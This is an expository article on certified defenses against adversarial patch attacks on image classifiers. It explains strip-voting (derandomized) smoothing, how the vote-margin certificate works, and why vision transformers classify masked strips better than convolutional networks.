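# Vision transformers and token dropping in certified defense against adversarial patches

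## Adversarial patches, certificates and the two kinds of image classifier

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial patch is a small contiguous region of the picture whose pixels an attacker sets freely to change that label. A certified defense is a classifier with a checking procedure that can prove, for many pictures, that no patch up to a stated size will change the label.

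One family of certified defenses, dating from 2020, labels many narrow strips of an image separately and takes a vote. The early versions were slow and misclassified many unattacked images. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) showed in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* that labeling the strips with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network considerably reduces both problems.

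### The patch attack

In the best-known demonstration of an adversarial patch, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017, *Adversarial Patch*) photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and VGG16, a convolutional network, classified the image as "banana" with 97% confidence. They then put a printed sticker on the table and took another photograph, which the network classified as "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in plain view.

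Brown and colleagues had optimized the sticker's pixels over many training images, pasting it into each at a random position, size and angle, so that it would work more or less anywhere, not just on that table. Their explanation is that a photograph may contain several things but only one label counts as right, so a network learns to pick out the most salient item, and the sticker is more salient than any real object.

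A patch attack changes few of an image's pixels but can change them by any amount, which is roughly what a person can do to a road sign with a sticker or paint. Most earlier attacks changed every pixel by an amount too small to notice.

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, write the threat model down exactly. Let x be the original image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and let r be a mask that equals 0 inside the patch region and 1 everywhere else. The attacker can then produce any image of the form

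r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x′

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and x′ is any image at all. The region is a square of side m, and it can lie anywhere. The attacker also knows the classifier and its defense in full. The defender knows only an upper limit on m.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* that a guarantee against square patches also covers every other shape that fits inside the square, because an attacker who controls a square can leave some of its pixels unchanged. But Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025) object in *Filtered-ViT* that real attackers and image faults often corrupt several separate regions at once, and that the guarantees of smoothed vision transformers do not extend well to that case.

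Newer architectures are still vulnerable to patches. In *STRAP-ViT*, Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) attacked an undefended ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, with a single patch of 40 by 40 pixels, about 3% of the image. Its accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, fell from 80.5% to 3.6%. The same attack reduced the accuracy of DINOv2, a transformer that learned its features from images without labels, from 83.8% to 7.2%. In the 2022 conference version of their paper, Salman and colleagues report that simple patch attacks easily break both ordinary convolutional networks and ordinary vision transformers.

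The success of an adversarial patch depends heavily on its position. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) used patches of 32 by 32 pixels, 2% of the image, and measured how often a classifier returned the label the attacker had chosen. Randomly placed patches succeeded 2.7% of the time on ViT-B/16 and 5.0% on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Patches placed on the region that weighed most in the classification, which the experimenters found with a heat map, succeeded 98.4% and 97.8% of the time, respectively. Testing only random positions would have made both networks look safe, which is a good reason to insist on a guarantee that holds for every position.

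Some of the more alarming recent figures come from much larger patches. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) hid people from four transformers in 40% to 99.97% of cases, with patches that covered 30% to 60% of the picture. No classifier can be expected to name an object that is mostly hidden, so these results are weak evidence about patches that cover 1% to 3%.

### From empirical defenses to certified ones

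The first defenses tried to find the patch and neutralize it. Local gradient smoothing, for instance, dims the image wherever neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they tend to inside a patch. Digital watermarking, another early method, masks dense clusters of pixels to which the classifier's error is unusually sensitive. Both defenses are empirical, meaning that the evidence for them is that they stopped known attacks.

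Chiang and colleagues tested the two methods with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks that someone designs with full knowledge of the defense. An attacker normally computes how each patch pixel influences the output and adjusts the pixels accordingly. Chiang and colleagues simply included the smoothing step in that computation. The masking step in digital watermarking has no usable derivative, so there they treated it as if it did nothing when working backwards from the output. That was enough:

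| Defense | Accuracy under an ordinary attack | Accuracy under an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Local gradient smoothing | 78% | 14% |
| Digital watermarking | 56% | 13% |

These figures are for patches of 42 by 42 pixels. At 60 by 60, the adaptive attacks left 3% and 5%. The attackers in this experiment could place patches only in the corners of the image, a much weaker threat model than the one above.

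Later empirical defenses have a mixed record. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) made patches that blend into their surroundings and tested them against six defenses around a ResNet-50. The attack succeeded between 78.6% and 100% of the time, even though the patches had been prepared on the undefended network. The patches were large, at 14% of the image, and the attack weakens as they shrink. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), which evaluates systems that locate objects within a scene, found that adaptive attacks easily bypassed one defense, SAC, while another, PAD, stayed relatively robust. Some empirical defenses may well be sound, but a failed attack cannot establish this, because a more skilful attacker may succeed.

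A classifier's accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound on its accuracy under the best possible attack. A certified defense provides a lower bound on that accuracy, which holds for any attack within the threat model.

Chiang and colleagues also built the first certified defense against patches. For a given patch position, they let every pixel inside the patch take any value from 0 to 1 and keep the other pixels fixed. They then compute, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each value in the network. If the lowest possible score for the right label is still higher than the highest possible score for any other label, no patch at that position can succeed. The check has to pass at every position, and a patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions in an image of 224 by 224. The intervals are also loose unless the network has had special training, which takes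 a lot of computation. Xiang and colleagues note that the method therefore works only for small networks and low-resolution images.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, instead used the vote over strips, which treats the network as a black box and needs no intervals.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate applies to one image and one patch size. It guarantees that no patch of that size can change the classifier's answer on that image, but not that the answer is right. For example, an image of a dog can be certified even if the classifier labels it a fox.

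Standard accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the classifier labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it both labels correctly and certifies at the stated patch size. Suppose a classifier labels 70 of 100 test images correctly and can certify 40 of those 70, along with 6 of the 30 it gets wrong. Its standard accuracy is 70% and its certified accuracy is 40%, since the 6 predictions that are stable but wrong count towards neither.

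Certified accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, so a defense that does badly on clean images must also have low certified accuracy. In the example, 30 images are classified correctly but not certified. A patch that changes their label may exist, or the proof technique may be too weak to rule one out. Accuracy against the best possible attack therefore lies between 40% and 70%.

Checking whether a label is correct requires a human label, which nobody has for a new photograph. Xiang and colleagues therefore treat certified accuracy on a labelled test set as an estimate of robustness in use, and make no claim about individual images in the wild. Voting methods can still certify a single new image, because the certificate depends only on the vote counts. Suppose a camera delivers an image that may already contain a patch. The clean original differs from the delivered image only inside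 one patch-sized region, so it is among the images an attacker could make from the delivered one. If the delivered image is certified, the clean original must therefore get the same label. The user then knows that any patch present did not change the label, although the label may still be wrong.

### How a convolutional network processes an image

A convolutional network processes an image with filters, which are small grids of learned weights, often 3 by 3. Each filter slides across the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it at each position. A layer applies many filters and passes the resulting maps to the next layer, whose filters slide across those maps in the same way. The receptive field of a number in the network is the part of the original image that can influence it. With 3 by 3 filters, the receptive field is 3 pixels wide after one layer, 5 after two and 7 after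 three. Spanning an image 224 pixels wide would take 112 such layers, so practical networks shrink their maps at intervals, which makes the receptive field grow faster. Even so, the network can combine information from distant parts of the image only after several layers. The convolutional networks in the experiments are residual networks, or ResNets, in which shortcuts add each block's input to its output.

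### How a vision transformer processes an image

The transformer began as an architecture for text. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied it to images in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* with as few changes as possible, by turning the image into a sequence that takes the place of a sentence.

The network first cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 square tiles, each 16 pixels on a side. The literature also calls these tiles "patches", but they are different from adversarial patches. Each tile holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A learned linear map turns those numbers into a vector, called a token, which also has 768 entries in the ViT-Base model.

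The token so far describes what the tile looks like but not where it was, so the network adds a position code, a learned vector specific to that place in the grid. The order in which the tokens arrive then carries no further information. The network also adds a class token to the 196 tile tokens. The class token represents no tile. It starts from a learned value and collects the information the network needs for the final decision.

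The 197 tokens then go through a stack of identical blocks, 12 of them in ViT-Base. Each block begins with self-attention. From every token it computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value, and it compares the query of each token with the keys of all the tokens, itself included. In the usual notation,

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens and d is the length of a key. The softmax function turns each token's comparison scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The result for each token is the average of all the values under those weights. A tile in the top left corner can thus draw on one in the bottom right in the very first block. ViT-Base carries out 12 such comparisons side by side in each block, each with its own learned weights.

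Fully connected layers then process each token separately, using the same weights for every token. As in a ResNet, each step adds its result to its input. After the last block, a linear layer turns the class token into one score per label, and the model predicts the label with the highest score.

Global attention helps to explain why a small patch can do so much harm. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe the mechanism as a hijacking, in which the patch draws large attention weights to its own tokens and through them corrupts the class token. But the ability to give any tile a large weight, or almost none, is also useful when most of an image is masked. The blocks also do not need exactly 197 tokens. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that a vision transformer can process sequences of any length that memory allows.

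Because of this flexibility, transformers need more training data than convolutional networks. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that locality is built into every layer of a convolutional network, whereas a transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from examples. When trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularization, their transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. They matched or outperformed the ResNets when trained on 14 million to 300 million images.

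### Datasets, models and patch sizes

The experiments repeatedly use two datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, typically resized to 224 by 224 pixels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels. Salman and colleagues enlarge the CIFAR-10 images to 224 by 224 so that the same networks can handle both datasets, but they check robustness at the original size, against patches of 2 by 2 and 4 by 4 pixels among others.

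The experiments compare three vision transformers with three residual networks, in pairs of roughly similar size. WRN-101-2 is a "wide" ResNet, with more filters per layer than an ordinary ResNet.

| Vision transformer | Parameters | Residual network | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T (Tiny) | 5 million | ResNet-18 | 12 million |
| ViT-S (Small) | 22 million | ResNet-50 | 26 million |
| ViT-B (Base) | 86 million | WRN-101-2 | 126 million |

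The transformer has fewer parameters in every pair, so where it comes out ahead, sheer size is not the reason.

On ImageNet, the usual patch sizes are 1%, 2% and 3% of the pixels. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so these correspond to squares with sides of 23, 32 and 39 pixels, after rounding up. A 32 by 32 patch covers exactly four of the transformer's 196 tiles if it lines up with the grid, and touches nine if it is out of line in both directions.

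## How votes over image strips become a guarantee

The vote over strips is called derandomized smoothing. Smoothing means classifying many altered copies of an input and returning the most common label. The network that labels each copy is the base classifier, and the whole procedure is the smoothed classifier. A patch can appear in only some of the copies, so if the winning label leads by enough votes, the patch is guaranteed not to change the result.

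### From random pixels to strips

Smoothing was originally random. Levine and Feizi's earlier defense, against attackers who change a limited number of scattered pixels, masked all but a few randomly chosen pixels in each copy of the image. Their best version for MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, kept 45 of the 784 pixels. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 pixels, too many to evaluate, so the method samples them and its certificates hold with high probability rather than certainty.

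Keeping random pixels also works poorly against patches, because scattered pixels are more likely than a block of the same size to include part of the patch. In an 8 by 8 pixel image with a 3 by 3 patch, four randomly chosen pixels include at least one from the patch 46% of the time. A 2 by 2 block also keeps four pixels, but it overlaps the patch in only 16 of its 64 possible positions, or 25%.

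In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi kept only adjacent pixels, either in a square block or in a strip running the full height of the image. An image has only one strip per pixel column, so the base classifier can label every strip. This makes the vote count exact and the certificate certain, which is why the method is called "derandomized". On CIFAR-10, against 5 by 5 patches, counting every strip instead of sampling raised certified accuracy from 50.4% to 57.4%, with each method at its best strip width.

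Showing two separate strips in each copy lowered certified accuracy from 47.8% to 39.2% when Levine and Feizi tried it on MNIST with strips one pixel wide. The second strip gives the base classifier information from another part of the picture, but a patch then touches a larger share of the copies. A patch 5 pixels wide touches 5 of the 28 single strips, or 18%, but 125 of the 378 possible pairs, or 33%.

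### Counting the strips that a patch can touch

Salman and colleagues use the single-strip version on images 224 pixels wide. They make 224 copies of each image, one for each starting column, and set every pixel outside the strip to zero. Strips that run off the right edge continue on the left. With columns numbered from 0 to 223, a 19-pixel strip that starts at column 215 keeps columns 215 to 223 and 0 to 9. Every column therefore appears in the same number of strips, and a patch at the edge of the image touches as many strips as one in the middle.

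The base classifier gives each strip one label. Write n_c(x) for the number of strips of image x that it labels c. The smoothed classifier returns the label with the largest count:

g(x) = arg max_c n_c(x)

Now let a patch be m pixels wide, with its left edge at column i, so that it occupies columns i to i + m − 1. A strip of width b that starts at column j occupies columns j to j + b − 1. The two share at least one column exactly when j is no smaller than i − b + 1 and no larger than i + m − 1. That range contains

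Δ = m + b − 1

starting columns, and Δ is the largest number of strips that one patch can touch. (Skipping some of the strips, or using square blocks, changes the formula for Δ but not the argument that follows.) With strips 19 pixels wide and a patch 32 pixels wide, Δ is 32 + 19 − 1 = 50. The other 174 strips contain no pixel of the patch, whatever the attacker draws and wherever it goes.

### The lead the winner needs

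The proof assumes the worst about the touched strips, namely that the attacker can choose the label of every one of them. Let x be the original image, x′ the attacked one, c the winning label on x and c′ any other label. Then

n_c(x′) ≥ n_c(x) − Δ  and  n_c′(x′) ≤ n_c′(x) + Δ

The winner keeps its place if its lowest possible count is still above the highest possible count of every rival, which is the case whenever

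n_c(x) > n_c′(x) + 2Δ for every c′ ≠ c

The factor of 2 is there because each vote that switches from the winner to the rival lowers the winner's count by one and raises the rival's by one, so the lead shrinks by two.

With Δ = 50 the lead has to exceed 100. Suppose that only two labels get any votes. A result of 163 to 61 is a lead of 102 and earns a certificate. A result of 162 to 62 does not, because an attacker who turns 50 strips could produce a tie at 112 each. Strips 37 pixels wide show the base classifier almost twice as much of the picture, but they raise Δ to 68, and the winner then needs 181 of the 224 votes. The same sums for the three usual patch sizes are:

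| Strip width | Patch side | Δ | Lead must exceed | Votes needed if only two labels get any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 23 | 41 | 82 | 154 |
| 19 | 32 | 50 | 100 | 163 |
| 19 | 39 | 57 | 114 | 170 |
| 37 | 23 | 59 | 118 | 172 |
| 37 | 32 | 68 | 136 | 181 |
| 37 | 39 | 75 | 150 | 188 |

A guarantee is hardest to get when only two labels receive votes. ImageNet has so many labels that wrong votes often scatter among them. If the runner-up has 20 votes, the winner needs only 121 at Δ = 50, and if each wrong vote goes to a different label, 102 are enough. The exact count is again an advantage, because randomized smoothing usually estimates only the winner's share. It then has to allow for all the other votes going to one rival, so it would require 163 every time.

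The rule also limits patch size. Even a unanimous vote is a lead of only 224, so Δ can be at most 111, and with 19-pixel strips the patch can be at most 93 pixels wide. Consistent with this limit, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* that earlier voting defenses certify nothing on ImageNet at 96 pixels. Their own method gives a weaker guarantee, that the true label stays among the k labels with the most votes. To push it out, an attacker has to divide the same Δ votes among several rival labels. At 96 pixels, this guarantee held for 29.9% to 57.3% of test images, depending on the dataset and on whether k was 5 or 10.

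### A finer check on the same votes

The 2Δ rule is stricter than necessary because it assumes that every strip the patch touches had voted for the winner. Some of those strips may already have been wrong, and the attacker gains little from changing them. In *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Metzen and Yatsura (2021) check each patch position separately. They set aside the votes that a patch in that position could affect, then check whether the winner's lead among the remaining votes is greater than the number set aside.

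Suppose Δ = 50, the winner has 150 votes and a single rival has 74. The lead is 76, so the image fails the 2Δ rule. But suppose the rival's votes are spread evenly enough that every run of 50 neighbouring strips includes at least 15 of them. Wherever the patch goes, the untouched strips hold at least 115 votes for the winner and at most 59 for the rival. Even if all 50 touched strips vote for the rival, it reaches at most 109, so the patch cannot change the winner.

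For the same trained network, Metzen and Yatsura found that this check typically certifies about 3 percentage points more of the test images, with no noticeable increase in running time. Their network collects votes differently, but the same arithmetic applies to strips. Salman and colleagues kept the simpler rule, so their certified accuracies are probably a little lower than their vote counts would support. *A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2023) refines the analysis further by combining several voting classifiers, each with its own masking scheme, and checking which combinations of labels a single patch could produce.

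### Why the base classifier can be any network

The proof requires the base classifier to be deterministic and to receive no information about the masked pixels. If a strip misses the patch, the original and attacked images differ only in masked pixels, so the classifier receives the same input for both and returns the same label.

The guarantee depends on nothing else about the network, not even its accuracy. A base classifier that gave every strip of every image the same label would have all its predictions certified, including the wrong ones. More accurate networks produce more certified correct predictions because they assign the right label to more strips.

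The two conditions rule out some careless implementations. A network that switches off random units while it runs, as many do during training, can label the same strip differently on different runs. Some normalization layers average over all the images in a batch. If such a layer is active and the strips of one image share a batch, pixels from the patch can influence the label of a strip that contains none of them, and the count of Δ is wrong.

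The mask can be represented in whatever way is convenient. Levine and Feizi added extra colour channels so that the network could tell a masked pixel from a black one. Salman and colleagues found this unnecessary and used zeros. Either way, the masked area is the same for every image.

This is why Salman and colleagues can replace a convolutional network with a vision transformer and keep Levine and Feizi's guarantee without a new proof. It is also why they can drop tokens. A tile wholly under the mask is all zeros in every image, so its token encodes only its position, and removing it cannot expose any masked pixel to the network. Tiles at the edge of the strip are kept, with their masked part still set to zero. Dropping tokens slightly alters the computation, so a few strips may get a different label. That would change the vote counts and perhaps which images are certified, but each certificate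 remains valid for the version of the network that produced the votes. *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) changes the transformer more drastically, confining attention to separate bands of the image, but still uses the same Δ and 2Δ rule.

Metzen and Yatsura's classifier processes the whole unmasked image once, using a convolutional network with very small receptive fields, and each output position casts votes. This is much faster than labeling copies separately, but it makes the guarantee depend on the architecture, because only the small receptive fields keep the patch from affecting most votes. An ordinary vision transformer could not replace that network, because the transformer's first attention block already lets every tile influence every other.

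### Voting above a threshold, and ties

In Salman and colleagues' method, each strip votes for exactly one label. Levine and Feizi's original method instead converts the network's outputs into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the strip votes for every label whose score reaches a threshold θ. With θ = 0.2, the value they chose for ImageNet, a strip can vote for up to five labels, or for none if no score reaches 0.2.

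The 2Δ rule still holds after this change. Each strip still gives any one label either 0 or 1 vote, so a patch can move each label's count by at most Δ. An attacker can now use one strip to add votes to several rivals, but the rule compares the winner with each rival separately, and a patch can shift each of those margins by at most 2Δ.

The threshold's benefit depends on the images. On MNIST it raised certified accuracy from 22.2% to 53.2%, again with each method at its best strip width. Many strips of a handwritten digit are entirely black, and a base classifier that cannot abstain gives them all the same arbitrary label, which can add many votes for a wrong digit. On CIFAR-10, where nearly every strip shows something, the gain was less than one point. Chen and colleagues keep the threshold in their transformer version, while Salman and colleagues leave it out. Omitting it leaves one less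 setting to tune, and the CIFAR-10 result suggests that this reduces certified accuracy only slightly on photographs.

Ties need a fixed rule, because a classifier that broke them at random would not be deterministic. Levine and Feizi break ties in favor of the label with the lowest class number. Under their certificate, a lead of exactly 2Δ is therefore enough against a rival with a higher class number, while a rival with a lower one requires a lead of one more vote. In the example of 162 votes to 62, the winner would be safe if it has the lower class number. Salman and colleagues always require a lead of more than 2Δ, which is simpler and requires at most one extra vote. Zhou and colleagues also count every tie against the true label.

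### Wide patches and tall ones

Δ depends on the patch's width but not its height. A certificate for m = 32 therefore holds against a patch 32 pixels wide and 224 tall, which covers 14% of the image, although it would be listed in the literature under 2% patches, the size of a 32-by-32 square. It also holds against several patches at once if they all lie within the same 32 columns.

Δ grows with the patch's width. A patch 64 pixels wide and 16 tall has the same area as one of 32 by 32, but with 19-pixel strips it gives Δ = 82. The lead then has to exceed 164, and in a two-way contest the winner needs 195 votes instead of 163. Rotating a square patch also increases Δ. A 32 by 32 patch rotated by 45 degrees spans about 46 columns, which gives Δ = 64.

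Metzen and Yatsura measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with rectangular patches of various shapes, each with an area of 24 pixels. The certified accuracy of column smoothing dropped to nearly zero against patches 24 pixels wide and 1 tall, or 12 wide and 2 tall. CIFAR-10 images have 32 strips. Under the formula, with strips 4 pixels wide, the width that worked best for Levine and Feizi, the 12-pixel-wide patch requires a lead of more than 30, so all 32 strips must agree. The 24-pixel-wide patch requires a lead of more than 54, which is impossible with 32 votes. Metzen and Yatsura's classifier, whose votes come from small square regions, certified at least 40% of the images for every patch shape.

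They conclude that column smoothing is not a general defense against patches, since an attacker need not use a square. This seems right if the defender knows only the patch's area. The certificate is still sound if the defender can bound the width. For patches 64 pixels wide, for example, the defender can set m to 64 and accept fewer certificates. But a certified accuracy "against patches of 2%" refers to squares, not to every rectangle of that area. Switching to horizontal strips would not solve the problem, because the certificate would then depend on the patch's height instead of its width.

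### Several patches

An attacker who uses several patches can touch more strips. Two 32-pixel patches far apart touch up to 100 strips, so the lead has to exceed 200, and the winner of a two-way contest needs 213 of the 224 votes. Three such patches would require a lead of more than 300, which is impossible. Patches close together require a smaller lead because some strips touch both.

Khanal and colleagues measured accuracy against several patches by running an attack, not by computing a certificate. They placed one to four patches in the corners of ImageNet images and found that smoothed vision transformers lost significant accuracy as they added patches. Their defense, which filters the image before the vote, kept 46.3% accuracy against four patches that each covered 1% of the image, at least 15 percentage points more than the defenses they compared it with.

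Corner patches are a mild test of strip voting, however. The two patches on the left share the same columns, as do the two on the right, and the left and right edges are neighbours because strips wrap around. Four corner patches of 23 pixels therefore count as one patch 46 pixels wide, with Δ = 64 for 19-pixel strips. Any image with a lead of more than 128 votes is provably safe from them. Four patches of the same size spread across the width of the image could touch 164 strips, which would make a certificate impossible.

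A similar calculation applies when the image to be certified may already contain a patch. The patch may have reduced the original lead by as much as 2Δ, and the check needs more than 2Δ to remain. The clean image therefore needs a lead of more than 4Δ to guarantee a certificate after an attack, the same as for two separate patches. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that earlier masking defenses, such as PatchCleanser, cannot guarantee this. Those defenses hide small areas of the image and check whether the results agree. Once a patch has changed the network's label on a certifiable image, the attacked version never passes that check. *MRCert* solves this by applying more masks, and reaches an adversarial certified accuracy of 35.1% on ImageNet for patches of 16 pixels.

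The guarantee covers only patch attacks. An attacker who changes every pixel slightly can influence all 224 votes. Levine and Feizi tried such an attack on CIFAR-10 and found that strip voting was somewhat less accurate under it than an undefended network.

### Small objects

Preventing any small region from deciding the vote causes a problem when the correct answer depends on a small region. An object v pixels wide appears in v + b − 1 strips, just as a patch does. If the object is 40 pixels wide and the strips are 19, it appears in 58 strips, and the other 166 show only background. Even if all 58 vote correctly, they fall far short of the minimum of 102 votes needed for a certificate against a 32-pixel patch. If no background strips voted for the correct class, the object would have to be at least 84 pixels wide for a certificate, and at least 145 if all the other votes went to a single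 rival.

Letting the background strips abstain would help the correct label win the vote, but it would not certify the prediction. Even if the correct label had 58 votes and every other label had none, an attacker who controls 50 strips could reduce its count to 8 and give another label 50.

There is little direct evidence on this limit. The closest is the blank MNIST strips, where the remedy was abstention. Results from Zhou, Wang and colleagues are also consistent with it. Using 19-pixel strips and the same kind of transformer, they got 70.3% standard accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and only 73.0% on a traffic sign dataset with 43. Many traffic signs share a shape and a border and differ only in a number or symbol, which most narrow strips cut through or miss. This may explain the low accuracy on traffic signs, though they did not test it.

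Background can supply some of the votes for a class. A strip of open water is evidence for a boat, and enough such strips may certify the prediction "boat" even when the boat is too small to secure the certificate alone. The same boat on a trailer would not get those votes.

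## Why transformers read narrow strips better than convolutional networks

A strip 19 pixels wide covers about 8.5% of an image 224 pixels wide. Salman and colleagues found that vision transformers label such strips correctly more often than residual networks of similar size, and they attributed this to the architecture. Other experiments partly support this explanation, but differences in training account for much of the gap, and in one comparison a convolutional network did better than a transformer of the same size.

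### The proposed mechanism

A convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere, including over the mask. For example, a 3 by 3 filter that detects vertical edges can have weights of −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. On an evenly lit wall where every pixel is 0.5, the terms cancel and the output is 0. The output is also 0 when the filter lies entirely inside the mask, where every pixel is 0. But when the left column falls on the mask and the right column on the wall, the output is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, a strong response to an edge that is not in the scene. Every strip has two such borders, each running the full height of the image.

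Later layers mix these false edges with real ones. After ten layers of 3 by 3 filters, every output in a 19-pixel strip depends partly on masked pixels. ResNet-50 also shrinks its feature maps until the last one is only 7 by 7. Each column of that map covers a width of 32 pixels in the original image, which is wider than the strip. The network then averages all 49 positions, masked or not, before it predicts a label.

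In self-attention, by contrast, the weights depend on what the tiles contain. A 19-pixel strip usually falls within 28 of the 196 tiles. If every token had the same comparison score, those 28 tiles would contribute only 14% of the class token's average. If training has raised the scores of visible tiles by 4 relative to the rest, the softmax multiplies their relative weights by e⁴, or about 55, and they contribute 90% of the average, wherever the strip lies. Attention can also connect the top of a strip to the bottom, 224 pixels away, in a single layer.

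Salman and colleagues expect transformers to do better because a transformer can attend to the small visible region from the start, while a convolutional network has to build up its receptive field over many layers and process masked pixels on the way. Their experiments compare the accuracy of the finished classifiers. Higher accuracy is consistent with this mechanism, but better training would also produce it, so the mechanism needs separate evidence.

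### Occlusion experiments on ordinary networks

Some of that evidence comes from networks not retrained for masked images. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) blacked out randomly chosen tiles in the ImageNet validation images. With half the tiles black, the transformer DeiT-S classified 70% of the images correctly. ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about as many parameters, fell to 0.1%, the accuracy expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. The larger DeiT-B still classified 37% correctly with 90% of the tiles black.

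DeiT-S has the same architecture as ViT-S but is trained with heavy data augmentation, meaning random alterations to the training images. The black tiles also stayed in the input, so the transformer handled them without dropping any tokens.

Naseer and colleagues then measured the correlation between the features of an original image and those of its masked version, using the features that each network computes just before it outputs a label. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of features rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

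| Network | Parameters | 25% of tiles black | 50% black | 75% black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| TnT-S | 23 million | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| T2T-24 | 64 million | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| DeiT-B | 86 million | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| ViT-L | over 300 million | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

All the networks except ResNet-50 are transformers. TnT-S is the fairest comparison because it is about the same size as ResNet-50. Its features change less when three quarters of the image is removed than ResNet-50's do when one quarter is removed.

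The attention maps only partly fit the proposed mechanism. Naseer and colleagues applied the same mask to every validation image and averaged DeiT-B's attention weights. The early layers attended to all areas, including the black tiles, and only the deeper layers concentrated on the visible tiles.

Long reach in the first layer may not be essential either. The Swin transformer computes attention within small windows, so its early layers cannot connect distant tiles. Naseer and colleagues tested it because it has no class token, and found that it too withstood occlusion better than ResNet-50. This suggests that content-dependent weights matter more than immediate access to the whole image.

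In another experiment, they set a random share of ResNet-50's features to zero at different depths, which helps to locate the damage. Zeroing a quarter of the features entering the first of the network's four stages cut accuracy to 0.14%. Zeroing a quarter at the entrance to the fourth stage left accuracy at 74%, and zeroing even three quarters just before the final averaging left it at 73.6%. The harm therefore arises when convolutions process the gaps, above all in the early layers, while averaging over many empty positions does little harm by itself. Redundancy may also explain part of the contrast, since features in the late stages draw on large, overlapping areas of the image and can substitute for one another.

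Two other explanations for the transformers' resilience have less support. Naseer and colleagues found that transformers depend less than convolutional networks on texture, which alone might be enough to recognize an object from scattered pieces. Transformers also don't seem to use their position codes to reconstruct the missing parts. When the researchers shuffled the tiles, which makes the position codes misleading, the DeiT models kept more of their accuracy than convolutional networks did.

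### From scattered tiles to strips

Black tiles scattered over an image don't imitate a strip mask well, because a strip mask hides one large area. When Naseer and colleagues used larger tiles, cutting the image into only 16 squares, each 56 pixels wide, and hiding a large share of them, the transformers' advantage over convolutional networks shrank considerably. They attribute this to the large gaps, which can remove every trace of the object and leave any network with nothing to recognize. If they are right, part of the transformers' advantage should also disappear on strips that miss the object.

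Another test is closer to the strip setting because the visible part of the input is a single rectangle rather than scattered squares. The experimenters shrank each image to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in one corner of a black 224 by 224 square, where it covered about a third of the area. DeiT-S classified 62.9% of these images correctly and ResNet-50 classified 5.4%. The accuracy of DeiT-S hardly varied from corner to corner, as one would expect if attention can use the visible region wherever it lies.

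This result shows that ResNet-50's failures are not limited to checkerboard patterns, but the test differs from strip voting in two important ways. The shrunken image contains the whole object rather than a slice of it, and strip voting trains its base classifier on strips. A network that fails on an unfamiliar mask may do much better after training on thousands of images masked that way.

### Missingness bias

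In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) coined the term "missingness bias" for errors a model makes because it reacts to the mask rather than to the remaining pixels. The team, which included all four researchers behind the work on smoothed transformers, was studying tools that explain a classifier's answer. These tools often hide parts of an image to find out which parts mattered, but the explanation is unreliable if the mask itself changes the answer.

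In one example, ResNet-50 labelled a partly hidden photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which parts were missing. A ViT-S with the corresponding tokens removed either kept the label "flatworm" or changed it to "sea slug". The label "crossword puzzle" makes some sense for an image covered in black squares, but it describes the squares rather than the animal.

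The same thing happened across the dataset. With half of each image black, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the experimenters hid the least important regions first, so the loss of useful information cannot be the main reason for the changes. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the new labels were unrelated to the original ones. When ViT-S changed its prediction, the new label was usually still related to the original.

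Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a sign of the same bias. Hiding tiles at random reduced ResNet-50's accuracy faster than hiding the most important tiles first. Important tiles tend to lie together, so hiding them produces a few large black areas, while hiding random tiles produces a maze-like pattern.

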